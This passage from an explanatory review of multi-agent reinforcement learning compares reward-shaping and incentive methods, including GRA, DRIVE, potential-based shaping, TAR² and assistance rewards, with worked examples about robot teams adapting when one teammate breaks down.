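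### Counting only the rewards an agent can affect

Rewards that an agent can't affect add noise to its training, so Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GRA*, leave them out. Their method uses a graph with a link from agent $i$ to agent $j$ if agent $i$'s policy can affect agent $j$'s reward. Agent $i$ then learns to increase

$$V_i=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i}r_j\Big]$$

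where $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains agent $i$ and the agents it can affect. If agent $i$ changes its policy, $V_i$ changes by exactly as much as the value for the whole team, because the other rewards stay the same. In a team of eleven where each agent can affect two others, each agent would train on three rewards instead of eleven. If the rewards vary independently and equally, this reduces the variance from $11\sigma^2$ to $3\sigma^2$.

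Each agent's critic also receives the neighbours' rewards through an attention layer, which learns how much to weight each one in the critic's estimate. These learned weights don't change the objective, which still counts every reward in $\mathcal{N}_i$ equally. Tang and colleagues found that including the rewards made learning more stable. Even a version in which agents used information only from their immediate neighbours outperformed MADDPG and MAPPO.

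The method gets its graph from the environment before training starts, so a graph built for working agents could be wrong after one fails. Suppose two robots inspect separate tunnels and neither can affect the other's reward. If one gets stuck and the other could tow it out, the graph needs a new link, or the working robot's objective will leave out the stuck robot's reward. Updating the graph would also remove the failed robot's reward from the objectives of robots that can't reach it, but it would never give that reward more weight than any other.

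### Incentives that favour whoever is behind

Weights and incentives can also stop working when the size of the rewards changes. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with DRIVE, a method in which agents exchange differences in reward. An agent that does at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts from its own reward the lowest difference it has calculated.

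In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, suppose one player keeps defecting while the other cooperates. The cooperator averages 0, so it offsets the defector's 5 with −5. The defector then trains on 0 and the cooperator on 5. With these swapped payoffs, cooperating is always better, because it gives a reward of 3 instead of 0 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 1 against a defector. Cooperating would still be better if all the payoffs were ten times as large, because the differences between them would grow by the same factor.

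Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in four games, with 20 runs of each. The rewards grew steadily, shrank, rose in steps or fluctuated during training. The first three patterns left cooperation under DRIVE largely unchanged. When rewards fluctuated, cooperation dipped as the rewards came close to zero but soon recovered. Cooperation fell in every case but one under a method with fixed incentives.

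All these patterns changed every agent's rewards in the same way, including the shrinking rewards that were meant to imitate wear in sensors or other hardware. A breakdown mainly affects one agent, and DRIVE could respond to that in an extreme way. Suppose a working robot earns $r_i$ and sends this number to its neighbours, and the lowest average among them is the stuck robot's, $\bar r_j$. If the working robot receives no such messages itself, it trains on

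$$r_i+(\bar r_j-r_i)=\bar r_j$$

The working robot's own reward cancels out. If it earns 10 while the stuck robot averages −1, it trains on −1 for that step, as if its self-weight were zero. This gives it a strong incentive to help if it can, but if it can't, the number it trains on doesn't reflect how well it did its own task. False replies are another risk, which Altmann and colleagues acknowledge. Because only the lowest reply counts, a faulty robot that reported a very low number could heavily penalise all its neighbours.

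Wei and colleagues' rule also favours the agent with less, but without any messages about differences. When returns are positive, the amount of its own return that agent $i$ would give up for a small gain of 1 to agent $j$ is

$$\frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ii}}\left(\frac{R_j}{R_i}\right)^{\rho-1}$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the two agents' returns. For Cleanup, the river-cleaning game, Wei and colleagues chose a self-weight of 0.3, a weight of 0.7 on the partner and $\rho=0.2$. With equal returns, an agent would give up about 2.3 to bring its partner 1. If the partner broke down and its return fell to a tenth of the agent's, this would rise to nearly 15. The rule would therefore respond to a breakdown without a failure detector, but the helper could make very poor trades.

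The rule worked well with healthy agents. It was tested in Cleanup with two agents, where every attempt to clean had a 50% chance of failing. Both agents did substantial cleaning in 9 of 10 runs, and they earned a combined 0.31 per step. When both agents trained on their average reward instead, only one cleaned in any run, and they earned 0.18. The unreliable cleaning affected both agents from the start, so this did not test a sudden failure. Wei and colleagues chose the weights by trial and error and leave learning them to future work.

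### Learning a reward from disrupted episodes

In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) learned a reward from examples of teams coping well or badly with disruption. In their main task, two agents pick apples from a tree, and the apples grow back faster when more are left. The researchers recorded 500 episodes of random behaviour in which some apples disappeared halfway through. They scored each episode by comparing it with undisrupted behaviour on four measures: how much each agent ate, how many apples were left, how equally the agents ate and how long they went without food.

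They then fitted a reward function that gives better-scoring episodes a higher total. For a pair of episodes where $\tau_a$ scored better than $\tau_b$, one version of the method minimises

$$\max\Big(0,\;\delta-\Big[\sum_{s\in\tau_a}R(s)-\sum_{s\in\tau_b}R(s)\Big]\Big)$$

where $\delta$ is the margin by which the better episode should win. If the margin is 1 and the totals are 5 and 4.6, the error is 0.6. Training pushes the totals apart until the error is zero. Each agent then trained on this learned reward plus a reward for the apples it ate itself.

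Each episode of the final test lasted up to 5,000 steps and included three disruptions. Some apples disappeared at step 1,250, apples temporarily grew back more slowly from step 2,500, and one agent moved at random from step 3,750 to step 3,900. The agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of 500 episodes, much less often than agents trained with ordinary rewards, and ate more apples in total. Their resilience score was significantly higher than that of agents trained only to eat apples, but not significantly higher than that of QMIX agents.

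These results combine all three disruptions, so they don't show how well the team coped with the malfunctioning agent alone. That agent also regained control after 150 steps, and the others did not learn during the test. In a larger test with four agents, the team ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 under ordinary rewards. However, the only added disruption in that test was the removal of apples.

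The learned reward could also misjudge an immobilised agent. The best version used six hand-designed features, including each agent's distance from the nearest apple and the number of apples around it, so an agent that could no longer pick apples would still appear well off if it had stopped among them. The method also requires a view of the whole environment, and its resilience score requires knowing when the disruption began.

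### Judging a teammate by one's own abilities

Mohamed and colleagues' agents estimate a teammate's rewards using models of their own rewards. On its own, this can make a teammate that has just done useful work look worse off than it is. In Cleanup, for example, an agent that has been cleaning hasn't eaten yet, although apples will soon grow. Some versions of the method therefore also include a look-ahead:

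$$x_{ij}=e_{ij}+w_V\,\gamma\,V_i(o_j)$$

Here $e_{ij}$ is a running total of what agent $i$ estimates agent $j$ has earned, and $w_V$ puts the two terms on the same scale. The term $V_i(o_j)$ is what agent $i$'s own critic predicts for agent $j$'s situation, so it estimates how well agent $i$ would do in agent $j$'s place.

This would probably give the wrong value for a failed agent. In the grid world, a working robot that can reach the last resource on its third step has an expected return of 6.2 at a discount factor of 0.9. An observer's critic could give the same value to a stuck robot in the same cell. But if nobody helps the stuck robot or takes the resource, its true return is close to −10, because it keeps losing 1 per step.

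A helper using this estimate might have too little incentive to help. It might also push the stuck robot close to a resource and then leave, because the estimate rises as the stuck robot gets closer, even though that robot can't cover the last few cells itself. The running total would reflect that the stuck robot was earning nothing, but the look-ahead would still be wrong. Letting every agent observe whether it is broken, and having each one break down occasionally in training, might fix this by teaching its critic the value of being stuck.

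Mohamed and colleagues didn't test agents with different abilities, but two of their experiments are relevant. In one, agents saw only a 15-by-15 window around themselves. Agents that were penalized for unequal rewards and used the look-ahead stopped cooperating, even though their estimates of each other's rewards stayed as accurate as before. Removing the look-ahead partly restored cooperation. The look-ahead can therefore do harm when an agent's critic doesn't fit its teammate's situation. Agents in another version kept cooperating. They used the estimates to decide how strongly to reinforce each action instead of adding them to the reward.

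In the other experiment, two of five Cleanup agents got twice as much reward from apples as the rest. The worst-off agent still did better when agents estimated each other's rewards than when they received the true rewards, and the total reward was similar. However, this difference between agents is a much smaller problem than a teammate that can't reach apples.

The look-ahead worked well when agents had equal abilities and a full view. The most productive Cleanup team, which received true rewards, collected 1,530 apples, but the two poorest of its five agents did 96% of the cleaning. The best team that estimated rewards and disliked inequality collected about 12% fewer apples, and each of its agents did about a fifth of the cleaning.

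### Added rewards that cancel out

The other kind of remedy keeps the team's objective and adds rewards to guide learning towards it. An ordinary bonus can encourage the wrong behaviour. For example, if a helper earned 5 every time it pushed a stuck robot next to a resource, it could earn more by repeatedly moving the robot away and back than by finishing the rescue.

Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds this reward whenever the state changes from $s$ to $s'$:

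$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose a stuck robot needs two pushes to reach the last resource. The potential is 0 at its starting position, 5 at the cell next to the resource, and 0 at the end of the episode. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first push adds 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the robot gets a reward immediately. The second push adds 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, which is worth −4.5 after one step of discounting. The additions cancel, leaving only the ordinary reward for reaching the resource.

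They also cancel out if the helper leaves after the first push. As long as the stuck robot stays next to the resource, every further step adds 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. If this continues indefinitely, the discounted losses add up to −4.5. In general, the additions from any sequence of states total $-\Phi(s_0)$, the negative of the starting potential, so they can't change which policy is best. (If an episode ends after a fixed number of steps, the final potential has to be zero, or part of the bonus remains.)

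*TAR²* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) sets out the equivalent result for several agents, first proved in 2011. Each agent can have its own potential, and the game keeps the same Nash equilibria. Any other form of shaping changes the equilibria in at least some games. However, the bad equilibria also remain. If a rescue needs two robots and neither gains by trying alone, "nobody helps" is still an equilibrium. Shaping with potentials can make the agents more likely to discover the rescue, but it can't rule out that neither helps.

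### What shaping can't do for a failed agent

A method that preserves the best policy can't give an agent a new goal. In the earlier example, a self-interested robot earns 7 by walking round the stuck robot and taking the last resource, and nothing by pushing the stuck robot onto it. If the starting potential is 4, shaping lowers both returns by 4 (ignoring discounting), so walking round is still better by 7. To make pushing the better choice, the designer has to change the objective, for example by giving the robot a large enough weight on its teammate's reward.

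But if the robots train on their unweighted total, the rescue already scores higher, because pushing gives the team 10 and walking round gives it 7 − 3 − 3 − 3 = −2. A potential that rises as the stuck robot gets closer to a resource could help the team find this plan without changing how much any robot's reward counts, so it would avoid the poor trades that a large column weight can cause.

The designer could keep this potential at zero until a robot fails. If the state records which robots are broken, the formula still applies and the additions cancel out. The method would need a failure detector, as Collaborative Adaptation does, but a false alarm would do less harm. It might slow learning by drawing attention to the wrong robot, but wouldn't make favouring that robot the best policy.

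Shaping might have helped Findik and colleagues' ordinary VDN teams after the breakdown, but the researchers didn't include it in their comparison.

### Dividing up a delayed team reward

A designer doesn't always know a good potential, and some teams get only one reward at the end of an episode. Kapoor and colleagues' method, TAR², learns to divide that reward among time steps and agents:

$$r_{i,t}=w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t}\;w^{\text{time}}_t\;R$$

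Here $R$ is the team's final reward. The time weights sum to 1, and so do the agent weights at each step. Suppose the team earns 10. If the third step gets 40% of the credit and agent 1 gets 75% of that, agent 1 receives 10 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 3 for its action at that step. Unlike the weights on teammates' rewards, these weights only divide up a single team reward.

A neural network learns from recorded episodes how to divide the reward. Its inputs are what each agent saw and did and how the episode ended, so it can link an early action to a later success. In a rescue, it might learn to credit the robot that made the first push even if the reward arrives only after the second push.

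Kapoor and colleagues tested TAR² in three simulated football tasks and three simulated battles, giving the teams no reward until the end of each episode. In all six tasks, teams trained with TAR² earned more than teams trained with any of four other ways of dividing the reward. In football, they matched or beat teams that received rewards throughout the episode. Without information about how the episode ended, TAR² did much worse and its results fluctuated more.

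According to the paper, adding these rewards to the team reward preserves the best policies because the method is consistent with potential-based shaping. This seems to hold only if an agent can't change its own share of the credit. Suppose one plan earns the team 10 and gives an agent half the credit, while another earns the team 12 and gives that agent a fifth. With the team reward included, the agent gets 10 + 5 = 15 from the first plan and 12 + 2.4 = 14.4 from the second, so it prefers the plan that is worse for the team. Potential-based additions couldn't cause this, because they would add the same total to both plans.

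After a breakdown, the network would at first divide credit as it had learned to when every agent worked. It keeps learning from stored episodes, so it could adjust, but episodes from before the breakdown might slow this down, as they might have done in the grid world. TAR² uses only the team reward, so it can't give the failed agent's gains extra weight.

### Keeping assistance rewards separate

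Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025), in *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, instead avoid the problem by keeping the extra rewards, which they call assistance rewards, separate from the true reward. Assistance rewards can take any form. Each agent learns one policy for the true reward and another for each assistance reward. A controller trained only on the true reward chooses which policy acts at each step. All the policies learn from the experience that any of them produces, so a policy trained on an assistance reward can find actions that are useful to the others.

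Yang and colleagues tested this in a battle between small teams in the video game StarCraft. The true reward, 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, came too rarely for agents to learn from it alone. The assistance reward was for damaging the enemy and gave agents no reason to protect themselves. Agents that trained on the sum of the two rewards won about half their battles. Agents with separate policies and a controller won nearly all of theirs, whether the underlying method was QMIX or MAPPO. An existing method with two policies per agent did about as well.

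In a team with a failed agent, the assistance reward could be that agent's own reward, and the controller could be trained on the team's unweighted total reward. One policy would then learn to help the failed agent as much as possible, and the controller would learn to use that policy only when helping raised the team's total. This could limit several of the problems described earlier, such as help that continues after a repair or harms the team's other work. If the designer wants agents to help even when this lowers the team's total, the controller's reward has to change too.

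The method wouldn't let a team respond immediately to an unfamiliar failure. A helping policy trained only with a working teammate may not be able to rescue a stuck one, and the controller must learn when a rescue is worthwhile. The team would have to train with failures beforehand or keep learning after the breakdown.

### When agents learn their own extra rewards

Learned rewards don't always help. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, 2025, presented at AAAI 2026) tested agents that each learned an extra reward from their own observations, using the standard task in which three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. A small neural network produced each agent's extra reward, and nothing ensured that the extra rewards would cancel out as they do in potential-based shaping.

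The table gives averages over three runs:

| Method | Final reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners with learned extra rewards | −24.20 ± 0.09 | 0.888 |
| Independent learners without them | −23.19 ± 0.96 | 0.960 |
| MAPPO, with a centralised critic | 1.92 ± 0.87 | 0.273 |

The learned rewards made no significant difference. Akella concludes that independent learners face a fundamental barrier that better reward shaping can't overcome, and that tasks requiring close coordination need centralised training.

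The comparison with MAPPO is hard to interpret. The environment's reward consists only of penalties for distance and collisions, so it can never be positive. MAPPO's score of 1.92 must therefore include the hand-designed bonuses that Akella added for covering landmarks and getting close to them. But MAPPO's agents covered far fewer landmarks than the others, so they should have earned less from the bonus for covering them. Akella suggests that they took up complementary positions, but this doesn't explain their positive score.

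The comparison between the two groups of independent learners is more direct, but it covers one way of learning extra rewards in one task. But Yi and colleagues got clear gains from agents that learned separately, and Mohamed and colleagues' independent learners cooperated in all three of their games. Both sets of agents had information that Akella's lacked. Agents in LToS received their neighbours' actual rewards, and Mohamed and colleagues' agents received a record of what their teammates saw and did. An agent that learns an extra reward only from its own observations may be unable to tell what a failed teammate would gain from its help.
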